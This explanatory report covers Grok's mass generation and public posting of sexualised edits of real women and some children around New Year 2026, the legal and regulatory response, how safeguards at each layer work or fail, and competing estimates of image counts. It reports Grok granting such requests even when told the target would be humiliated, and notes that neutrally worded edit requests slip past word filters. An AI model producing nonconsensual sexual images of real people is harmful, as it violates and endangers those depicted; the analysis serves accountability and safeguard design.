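# Grok's Sexualised Images of Real People and the Legal Response

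## What happened when X users asked Grok to undress people?

Elon Musk bought the social network X, then called Twitter, in 2022. His company xAI released Grok, a chatbot that writes text and makes and edits pictures in response to written requests, in November 2023. In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to undress the people in other users' photographs, most of them women and some of them children, and Grok posted the results publicly on X. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Ministers and regulators in several countries protested within the week. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia took action against the companies for promoting X and Grok as safe, according to Duncan (2026), in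 *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, an announcement from Oregon's Department of Justice.

Regulators and courts writing about the affair often use these terms. A deepfake is an image, recording or video altered or generated with AI so that it appears to show a particular person or thing. Nudification means using AI to alter a photograph of a clothed person to make them appear naked or nearly naked. A nonconsensual intimate image is a nude or sexualised image of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, whether a camera or a computer produced it. Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is sexual imagery of children, which most countries outlaw. Legal definitions of CSAM vary, and a picture of a child in a bikini that a researcher codes as sexualised may or may not meet them. It is similarly uncertain whether many of the pictures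 of adults meet legal definitions, because they showed people in swimwear or underwear rather than naked.

The companies have since changed owners and names, which makes the lawsuits confusing to read. X Corp. runs the network, and X.AI LLC, or xAI, developed the chatbot. On 28 March 2025 their holding companies became sister subsidiaries of X.AI Holdings Corp., and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the direct parent of X.AI Holdings Corp. xAI has since gone by SpaceXAI and by SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026), Oregon's complaint names two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence, along with X Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX's full name). The Attorney General of Virginia's announcement, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against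 SpaceX*, calls SpaceX the parent company of X, xAI and Grok. xAI remains the clearest name for the chatbot's developer.

### Early cases and the "Edit image" button

xAI added an image generator to Grok in August 2024, using another company's model, and switched to its own model, Aurora, that December. Users typed requests in a Grok chat window, at first only inside X and later also on a separate Grok website and app. In this early period, only the user who requested a picture could see it, unless they shared a link. The dates come from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses.

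In March 2025 xAI extended image generation to the Grok account, which it runs on X. Anyone can tag the account in a conversation, and the chatbot replies in the same thread. About a month later the account could also edit pictures. A user could then reply to a stranger's photograph and ask for a change, and the altered version would appear beneath the original, visible to everyone who could read the thread, including the person in the photograph.

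People used this to undress women almost at once. Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed the requests, and Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, broke the story for the news site 404 Media on 6 May. Newcombe, following it up for Gizmodo, wrote that Grok refused requests for full nudity but answered others with a picture of the woman in lingerie or a bikini, or occasionally with a link to a separate chat containing it. Dozens of users made such requests, and the practice apparently caught on first in Kenya. Grok began to decline the requests once the story was out, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. These refusals did not last through the end of 2025.

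In July xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for adult content. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada highlighted that the new model was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. xAI used the model in every version of Grok, public and private.

The "Edit image" button followed on 23 and 24 December. It appeared on pictures across X, including other people's, and clicking it took the user to Grok's website to make the change. Musk advertised it on Christmas Day with a video in which a user adds two children to a photograph of a couple. X did not notify people when users edited their pictures, and offered no way to opt out, as PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) complained on 29 December. The objections PetaPixel collected came largely from artists, some of whom said they would stop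 posting their work. They were worried about consent and unauthorised changes in general, and not yet about undressing.

### The surge at New Year

X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they learned what users were doing on 28 December and began investigating that day. The same day, the Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls in sexualised clothing, whose ages it estimated at between 12 and 16.

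On 31 December Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, which Grok had made, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body laid over it. Conger and colleagues say the surge in interest began with those posts. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph on X of herself at home with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to undress her in it, but thought little of them because she assumed the chatbot would refuse. "I was naive," she told Reuters (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026). Altered images showing her nearly naked were soon circulating on X.

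Accounts differ on what set off the surge. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, says that complaints began to pour in after the button appeared, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also connects the harm with its introduction. But the button was live for about a week of the quieter nine days, and the count rose sharply only after Musk's posts. The count can't rule out the button as a cause, because the Times counted only what the Grok account posted and would have missed pictures that people made with the button and uploaded themselves. Still, the timing fits a trend that spread by example at least as well as it fits a new feature, since each public reply showed onlookers that the request worked.

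### Which tool made the pictures?

By January 2026, users could get Grok to alter a photograph in three ways, and much early coverage did not distinguish between them.

Most of the harm that drew public attention came from images the Grok account posted in public replies. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the concerns arose primarily from these images, and faulted xAI for never assessing the account's privacy risks separately. xAI argued that the account only gave people another way to access existing services. The Commissioner answered that a picture posted in a public thread affects the person in it differently from one shown in a chat window. The best-known counts cover these public replies, including the hourly figure in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

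The "Edit image" button put an editing tool within one click of every photograph on X. The edited image stayed with the user who made it until they downloaded or posted it.

The Grok website and app, where people used Grok Imagine directly, were private by default, as was the Grok chat window inside X. Wired reported on 7 January that the sexual material on the website and app was far more graphic than what appeared on X. It is hard to say how much of it depicted real people. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it could not reliably determine how many harmful deepfakes the website and app had produced. Conger and colleagues found that the website and app continued to produce sexual content when X later restricted the public account.

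Users could get Grok to undress people without "Spicy" mode, a feature of Grok Imagine, although several early reports blamed that mode for everything. Journalists at the Indian broadcaster NDTV watched a user post a woman's picture, tag the Grok account with a request, and receive the altered version within minutes, with no special mode needed. The cases of May 2025 are stronger evidence, since they came two months before Grok Imagine existed. *Global Backlash and Legal Pressure Follow Grok’s Explicit Images* (Adarsh, 2026), published by the Indian site Sify on 7 January, nevertheless attributes the whole affair to the "Spicy" feature. NDTV did much the same, and misdated the launch of Grok Imagine to December.

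There is some truth in the "spicy" explanation, though. From July, the same model generated the images in Grok's public replies, and its ability to preserve faces made them more convincing. Chan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, written for the Associated Press, that the problem emerged after the launch of Grok Imagine and snowballed in late December, when Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to alter pictures that other people had posted.

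### The first week of January

Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026) reported that on Friday 2 January the Grok account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and "isolated cases" in which users had received images of minors in minimal clothing. Newspapers quoted this as an admission, but it is a doubtful one because the chatbot generates the account's posts. xAI itself answered journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies".

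French ministers alerted prosecutors that Friday and asked the country's communications regulator to look for breaches of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to take down unlawful content, review how Grok worked and report back. The deadline passed with no public update from the government. On Saturday the Malaysian communications regulator announced that it was investigating X users and would summon a company representative.

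Musk's first public reaction was to a picture of a toaster in a bikini, which he said he couldn't stop laughing about. On 3 January he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X repeated this the next day, adding that it removes illegal content and permanently suspends the accounts responsible. Both statements blamed the users, and the company has kept to that position. In November 2026 its spokesperson told Silverman that the people responsible had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some no doubt were, but Grok was still granting plainly worded requests on 6 January, according to Chan.

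By then the complaints had reached senior officials in several countries. On Monday 5 January a spokesman for the European Commission called the images illegal and "appalling", and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said it had made "urgent contact" with X and xAI. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told X on Tuesday to deal with the matter urgently. The Paris prosecutor's office widened an existing investigation of X to include sexual deepfakes. In Brazil the lawmaker Erika Hilton reported both X and Grok to federal prosecutors and the data protection authority, and the speaker of the Polish parliament used the affair to argue for a digital safety bill. By Wednesday 7 January no regulator had fined X over these images, and no country had blocked Grok.

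The images did not draw wide attention until January, eight months after the first cases. Federica Fedorczyk, in an expert comment for the University of Oxford (2026), pointed out that victims had raised concerns earlier, but that wide attention came only when Grok sexualised images of minors, produced a picture of the Princess of Wales in a bikini, and filled X with such images of women.

### What it did to the people in the pictures

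Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University with more than 34,000 followers on X, first noticed altered pictures of herself in December. Users had taken photographs she had posted, some showing her in gym clothes, and at first made mild changes to her hair or make-up. Then the requests turned sexual and, in her words, "really escalated". She saw many of the results because Grok had posted them among the comments on her page. "Someone has hijacked your digital body," she said in AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026), adding that she had wanted to hide herself and later felt rage. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that studied the images, told AFP that public posting carries a higher risk of direct harassment than private nudification apps do. In The Independent's *‘I feel violated and dehumanised after X’s Grok AI stripped me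 naked’*, Dixon had similarly said that sending the picture back to the woman in it was a "power move" on top of making it.

Complaining could make things worse. When Samantha Smith posted on X about what users had done to a picture of her, some of those who replied had been through the same thing, but others asked Grok for more pictures of her. "It looked like me and it felt like me," she told the BBC, according to Dawn. X told women who had reported degrading images that the content broke none of its rules, according to replies seen by The Independent.

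Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Grok on 5 January that she did not consent to being undressed, and that one of the photographs it had altered was taken when she was 14. She asked for the pictures to be removed, but NDTV found that they were still on X. She sued xAI ten days after her message. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that after she spoke out, X removed her verified status without notice and did not refund the $8 a month she paid for it.

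### Main events to December 2026

- **6 May 2025:** 404 Media reports that the Grok account undresses women on request.
- **23–24 December 2025:** xAI adds the "Edit image" button to pictures on X.
- **31 December 2025:** Musk posts a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surge.
- **2 January 2026:** French ministers alert prosecutors, and India gives X 72 hours to act.
- **8 January 2026:** X limits image requests to the Grok account to paying users.
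- **10–11 January 2026:** Indonesia blocks Grok, and Malaysia follows.
- **12 January 2026:** Ofcom opens a formal investigation.
- **14 January 2026:** California's attorney general opens an investigation of xAI.
- **15 January 2026:** St. Clair sues xAI, and Canada's Privacy Commissioner opens an inquiry.
- **26 January 2026:** The European Union announces an investigation.
- **2 February 2026:** SpaceX becomes the parent of the group that owns X and xAI.
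- **3 February 2026:** French investigators search X's offices in Paris.
- **16 March 2026:** Three teenagers from Tennessee sue xAI.
- **20 April 2026:** Musk fails to appear for a hearing with Paris prosecutors.
- **3 June 2026:** The British member of parliament Jess Asato sues xAI.
- **11 June 2026:** Canada's Privacy Commissioner finds that X Corp. and xAI broke privacy law.
- **23 November 2026:** Oregon and Virginia announce suits against SpaceX and its affiliates.

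## How did one reply produce and publish an image, and what could have stopped it?

An image-editing model takes a photograph and a written instruction and returns a new picture. Software converts both inputs into lists of numbers that represent what the photograph contains and what the user wants changed. A diffusion model, a common kind, then starts from random noise and adjusts it over many small steps until it forms a picture that fits the photograph and the instruction. Developers train such models on enormous collections of captioned pictures.

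Because the photograph doesn't show what is under a person's clothes, the model invents a body typical of the pictures in its training data. It keeps the face, pose and background close to the original, so anyone who knows the person will still recognise them.

Companies usually put filters and other software around a model before they offer it to the public, and whether a tool undresses people depends a great deal on these additions. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,940 pairs of photographs and instructions on four systems. Grok was not one of them, but two of the four used the same underlying model, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen carried out every request when the researchers ran it on their own machines, while Alibaba's commercial version blocked 61.9% of the requests that involved unsafe sexual images.

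### Four steps in one reply

Making and posting a sexualised fake of a real person used to take four steps, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a study from Delft University of Technology (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). Someone had to find a tool, typically a nudification site or app, or a model adapted for the purpose. They then had to get a photograph and upload it, generate the picture in private, and post it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and people could still decide not to post the picture after making it.

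The Grok account combined creating and publishing an image into one step. The tool was already inside X, and the photograph usually was too. Because the chatbot replied in the thread, generating the picture also published it, so the user never had to decide separately to distribute it. Salvaggio (2026) pointed out in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* that anyone could browse the results by scrolling through the replies and media on the account's profile.

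Combining image generation and publication also removed a safeguard that exists when separate companies handle them. If someone posts a picture from a nudification site on a social network, the network had no part in making it and may well take it down. With Grok, the same corporate group supplied the tool, posted the picture and employed the moderators.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) shows how unusual this is. It draws on more than a hundred sources to map 11 kinds of technology behind AI-generated intimate images, and groups them by role. Datasets, models and the apps people use to reach them create the images, and websites and social networks distribute them. Search engines, advertisements, app stores and online communities help people find the tools. Hosting companies and code-sharing sites keep everything running, and payment companies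 collect the money.

They then used the map to analyse five news headlines about Grok from 7 to 9 January 2026. Besides the chatbot and X, the stories involved the app stores that carried them and a Telegram channel where thousands of people worked on getting round Grok's limits. Payment processors became involved once X restricted the feature to subscribers. The map doesn't measure how much each technology contributes, so a regulator can't use it to decide where to start.

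### The layers of safeguard

A company can try to stop these images at six points, from the data it trains on to the moment of publication.

**Training data.** A model trained on few nude pictures will be bad at making them. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not generate images of men because its training pictures were all of women, as Ding and colleagues recount. But large datasets are hard to clean, and researchers have found known CSAM in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers have used to train image generators. Even after developers filtered their data, some models could still generate CSAM, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Filtering would have done even less about the pictures on X, because many showed people in swimwear and developers are unlikely to remove every beach photograph from a general-purpose dataset.

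**The model's own refusals.** Developers also train chatbots to decline certain requests. A chatbot can respond to the meaning of a request, while a simpler filter only matches words, but it refuses only what its developer has decided it should. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that at New Year Grok was still typically refusing requests for nudes but not for revealing clothes. Grok could therefore refuse, but xAI had set it to allow most of what users were asking for.

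A separate program can screen the text of a request before it reaches the image model. This takes little computing power and catches people who state plainly what they want. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT Image blocked 87.1% and 81.6% of openly harmful instructions. When the photograph was harmful and the instruction neutral, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%. Both systems evidently relied mainly on the text, and perhaps on particular words in it. GPT Image refused every instance of one harmful instruction but allowed a third of the instances of another, although OpenAI's moderation tool had given the two instructions identical risk scores.

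The Delft study shows why word filters work poorly against sexualised edits. Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after X announced new limits. They confirmed 1,526 conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one, about 3% of the conversations in which Grok made an image. They then used software based on language models to sort summaries of these conversations by the kind of change requested. Many conversations fall under several headings.

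| Change requested | Share of the 1,526 conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Clothing removed, or more nudity | 42.2% |
| A specific costume | 28.4% |
| Added effects, props or people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or angle | 20.2% |
| A different fabric or transparency | 14.7% |
| Larger body parts | 10.3% |
| A different cut of garment | 9.9% |
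| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| A changed face or expression | 5.1% |

Some of these requests are blatant, and a competent filter should catch them. Many others would be unremarkable in a conversation about fashion photography. A request to alter a hem or turn someone round contains no forbidden word, and three-quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of change. Sometimes the user attached a picture of a costume and asked Grok to transfer it, so the text alone showed almost nothing about what the user wanted. Other requests were complaints about Grok's previous attempt, which can't be understood without seeing that attempt.

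The low figure for swimwear may also mean that users had switched to other outfits, as one would expect if xAI had blocked a list of garments. Bikinis were the best-known request in January, and X named them in its new limits. The study can't confirm a switch because it has no data from before the limits.

Fontana and colleagues conclude that a safeguard has to assess the whole conversation: the original post, the request, any attached pictures and the result. xAI seems to have reached a similar view. In 2026 it told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it was developing and testing a check that considers the context of requests.

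**A check on the input photograph** is little help, because the photograph someone wants to nudify is usually an ordinary picture of a clothed person. Image classifiers are good at recognising nudity itself, and sexual content was the category in which the systems tested by Yang and colleagues responded most strongly to the picture. An innocent picture may even make a system more lenient. GPT Image's block rate for openly harmful instructions fell to 68.5% when the researchers paired them with everyday photographs from another dataset, although Gemini's did not fall.

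A more useful check would detect whether an image shows a real person, or someone who might be a child. OpenAI used a broad version of this check when it released the video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, three months before the surge on X. It restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. Such a restriction also stops people from making harmless edits to their own family photographs, which is the use Musk was advertising on Christmas Day.

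A company can reduce that drawback by assessing the photograph and the request together. In April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* listed separate checks on the request, the input image and the finished image. The September *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* adds a combined analysis of image and request to look for malicious edits.

**A check on the finished image** is the strongest of the technical layers because it doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request. OpenAI tested its complete set of safeguards with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. In the sexual category, the share of prompts that led to a forbidden picture the user would have seen was 0.52% with one of its two new models, 1.04% with the other, and 2.07% with the previous version. OpenAI ran these tests itself on a fixed set of prompts, and it warns that the results don't represent ordinary traffic. They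 do show how much depends on blocking. The model with the 0.52% rate mostly produced something harmless when given violent prompts, but with sexual ones the safeguards had to stop 89.1% of attempts.

A finished picture of a woman in a bikini may look just like a holiday snap, so one has to compare it with the original to see that someone has undressed her. Fontana and colleagues made this comparison by running Qwen3.5, a freely available model that can analyse images, on their own computers. It flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 58% of those. If X had used the same method to hold pictures back, it would have delayed about one in twenty, and roughly two-fifths of the delays would have been mistakes. Those delays seem a modest burden for a tool that posts pictures of other people in public.

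Such a check would still miss some cases. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of 200 conversations and agreed substantially, though far from perfectly, on which ones counted, differing over whether a picture showed a real person and whether it was intimate. Image analysis also cannot establish consent, and in 57 of the 1,526 conversations the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

**Review before publication.** The last option is to let the tool make the picture but not post it automatically. Human reviewers could not have checked every image, since Grok was posting nearly half a million a day at the peak, but they could have checked those flagged by an automatic system. X could also have had Grok send edits of other people's photographs privately to whoever requested them, much as the "Edit image" button did. Under either measure, users could still have made a picture and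 posted it themselves, but they would have had to post it as a separate step, and Grok would not have placed it directly under the woman's own post.

### What is known about Grok's safeguards

xAI did have several of these layers, at least by its own account. It told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that before the surge it already filtered both requests and outputs, partly with classifiers that looked for key words. It also moderated content and used lists of known CSAM, including one from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit. The Commissioner found these safeguards insufficient, given how many images had got through.

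xAI underestimated the danger in its privacy assessment. It recognised that someone might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. It relied partly on limiting requests from people who had not logged in, so that anyone misusing Grok would need an account xAI could ban. This offered no protection on X, where users already need an account to tag Grok. The assessment also did not cover the possibility of large numbers of users making such images at once. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's yearly risk reports to the European Union never mentioned Grok.

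Other claims about what went on inside the companies come from former employees and have not been tested in court. The fullest account is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Musk and the companies did not respond to their detailed questions.

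Two of the people the Post spoke to said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people in similar roles. Vergnolle compares this figure with an estimated 83.5 million monthly Grok users at the end of the year. The staffing figure needs some care because Vergnolle attributes it to internal documents, whereas the Post attributes it to the two people. The team also may not have been in charge of image filters, since its job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior leaders shared other responsibilities for safety, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, just before the "Edit image" button appeared.

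The sources also told the Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Those teams struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI when they had concerns. One person explained that X detected CSAM mainly by matching uploads with a database of known illegal images, which wouldn't include a picture Grok had just made.

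Some allegations concern how xAI trained Grok. xAI at first told staff who reviewed Grok's output to skip sexual material so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it, but two people said this had changed by the summer of 2025. Someone who worked on the image generator was told it was fine to label AI-made nudes. From the spring of 2025, the same person often saw requests to undress people, and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90% of them. This is one employee's estimate, though it is consistent with the cases that 404 Media reported in May. Plaintiffs have gone further, alleging in one suit that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails" and in another that it trained Grok on CSAM.

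### Nudification sites and rival chatbots

People could digitally undress someone in a photograph long before Grok, and with more explicit results. Dedicated sites and apps, now a considerable business, offer full nudity and sexual poses, usually for a fee. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could fully or partly undress women in photographs (cited by Ding and colleagues). People had downloaded them more than 705 million times. Users with some technical skill can also adapt a freely available model to generate images of a particular person. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that as few as 20 photographs are enough.

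Grok's public pictures were milder than this, but they were easier to get. A user needed one photograph and, until 8 January, didn't have to pay. The tool was also part of a network users were already on, so they didn't have to look for a disreputable website. For the person in the picture, the bigger difference was that Grok posted it publicly.

Other mainstream chatbots are a closer comparison. Wired reported in December 2025 that users had got Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) retells one case from a Reddit forum, where a user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to undress her, and someone soon shared an altered version. The *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) cites the same exchange alongside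 the requests on X, and notes that it took place in a community devoted to evading safeguards, which was later shut down.

A Reuters test better shows how the chatbots handled ordinary requests. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters asked Grok to alter photographs after X had announced its new limits. Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of the first 55 prompts, according to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, and for 29 of 43 in a second round. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every one of the same or nearly identical prompts. Reuters noted that none of the prompts asked for full nudity, so the results don't show how the four chatbots compare on the most explicit material.

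These findings are compatible because the Wired report shows that determined people could get past the safeguards at Google and OpenAI, while the Reuters test shows that the safeguards stopped people who simply asked. Grok failed to stop people who simply asked, even when they volunteered that they were doing harm.

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* acknowledges that competing generators can make such pictures, as can Photoshop with more work, but says that Grok published its output directly on X. That difference answers most of the objection that Grok was singled out for something every image tool can do. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike how any other image altering (AI) service works".

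Stricter safeguards would certainly have sent some people to other tools, but probably not most. Ding and colleagues report that when the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of those models to another site, Hugging Face. Those users were committed hobbyists, whereas about four-fifths of the 839 users who obtained a sexualised picture in the Delft sample appear in it only once. The sample covers only part of what they did on X, so some of them probably made more. Still, most of them seem unlikely to have found a nudification site, paid for it, and then posted the result under a stranger's photograph.

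## How many images were made, and of whom?

The Grok account posted between about 1.8 million and 3 million sexualised images on X in roughly ten days around New Year 2026. The lower estimate comes from the New York Times and covers only images of women. The higher one comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online abuse, and also includes images of men and children. Neither organisation established whether each picture showed a real person who had not consented, so neither figure is an estimate of nonconsensual intimate images. Nobody has published an estimate of those for January, but the number would probably be large because so many users were replying to other people's photographs.

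### The first counts

On Friday 2 January, Reuters reporters made an early count of public requests to Grok. Over ten minutes at midday, US Eastern Time, they found 102 requests to put someone in a photograph in a bikini. Most of the targets were young women. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) reports that Grok fully complied at least 21 times and partly complied seven more, sometimes by stripping a woman only to her underwear. At that pace, users would have made about 14,700 such requests in a day and Grok would have fully or partly met about 4,000, but Reuters didn't offer a daily figure, and ten minutes is a small sample for estimating one. Most of the requests also disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so anyone counting later would have missed them.

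*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an analysis for AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that the Grok account posted from 25 December to 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. Bouchaud did not filter the images by subject, and used Google's Gemini to describe the people in each one. Gemini found someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. The women's median apparent age was 22.5, compared with 31.5 for the men.

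Gemini classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. That includes 18-year-olds, who are adults in most countries, and children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud reviewed these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the whole sample. Some of the children Grok depicted looked younger than five.

Bouchaud gave no total, so converting the 53% into a daily number requires a total from another source. Conger and colleagues' figures for 22 to 30 December average about 34,600 Grok images a day, and 53% of that would be about 18,000. The true daily number for Bouchaud's period was probably higher because that period also includes the first two days of the surge.

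Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes and social media, found that the Grok account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours of the surge, from 5 to 6 January, Bloomberg reported. That is about 161,000 a day. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of the full Bloomberg article. These figures imply about 189,000 images of all kinds a day, well under half the average that Conger and colleagues found for that period. Oh may have captured only part of the account's output, in which case 6,700 is too low.

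Bloomberg compared the hourly figure with an average of 79 new images an hour at the five other leading sites for AI undressing. Grok's figure was about 85 times as high. But if 79 is the average for each site, Grok made about 17 times as many images as the five combined, which made 395 an hour. The comparison is rough either way, because Grok's pictures on X were mostly milder than what those sites offer.

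### The estimates in the millions

The two largest estimates came out on 22 January, and both started from the total number of images the Grok account had posted. Conger and colleagues got their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Tweet Binder found more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, or about 490,000 a day, 14 times the rate of the nine days before.

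The reporters then ran 525,000 of the images, all from 1 to 7 January, through two AI models. One identified images of women and the other identified sexual images. After checking a selection by hand, the reporters concluded that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. Applying 41% to 4.4 million gives 1.8 million, or about 200,000 a day. This estimate assumes that the first and last of the nine days resembled the seven in between. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Because a sex video differs from a picture of someone in a bikini, the comparison is a better guide to how fast Grok worked than to relative harm.

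CCDH's report, *Grok floods X with sexualized images*, uses a much smaller sample from a slightly longer period. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December. (Conger and colleagues say the period ended on 8 January, which fits 11 days; some other accounts say 9 January.) According to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 as sexualised, and 101 of those as likely to show children.

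CCDH scaled up its sample of 20,000 images to the 4.62 million on X, so each sampled image represents about 231. The 12,995 sexualised images in the sample give an estimate of 3,002,712 on X, or about 273,000 a day over 11 days. The 101 sexualised images of children give 23,338, or about 2,100 a day. CCDH's widely quoted figure of one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds comes from dividing the number of seconds in those 11 days by the same estimate.

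A random sample of 20,000 images gives more reliable estimates for common types of image than for rare ones. The margin of error from chance is only about 30,000 either way for the total of 3 million, while the range for images of children is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. These figures don't account for mistakes in classifying the images, which matter most when judging age. If ten of the 101 sampled images classified as showing children actually showed young-looking adults, the estimate would fall by about 2,300.

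CCDH described its analysis as "AI-assisted" in its table, while a spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Both may be true, if people reviewed what the software had selected. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the Grok figures appeared.

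| Source | Period | What it counted | Result | Equivalent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Bikini requests that Grok fully or partly met | 28 of 102 | 4,000 |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images with people in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 | 18,000, using a borrowed total |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |
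| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% of 4.4 million | 200,000 |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of 4.6 million | 273,000 |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of likely children | 0.5% of 4.6 million | 2,100 |

Reuters' figure is so low that its reporters must have seen only a small part of the traffic. Grok posted an average of about 3,400 images every ten minutes over those nine days.

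The last two totals for adults are harder to reconcile, since they differ by 1.2 million but describe nearly the same images. The dates explain little of this. Applying CCDH's 65% to Conger and colleagues' 4.4 million images gives about 2.9 million, so nearly nine-tenths of the gap comes from the difference between CCDH's 65% and Conger and colleagues' 41%. Part of that difference arises because only CCDH's figure includes men. If women made up 81% of the people in CCDH's sexualised images, as they did among the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, leaving out the men would reduce 65% to about 53%. The rest presumably comes from how each group decided which images were sexualised. CCDH counted any photorealistic person in swimwear, while Conger and colleagues used a model to identify sexual images and meant their number as a minimum.

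### Sexualised, undressed or illegal

CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it was a photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids. Its researchers did not look at what users had asked for, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out. A woman Grok invented from a written description counts the same as a real person whose photograph someone altered, as does a swimmer who was already wearing a swimsuit in the original photograph. The count therefore cannot show how many people Grok undressed or how many of the images were CSAM.

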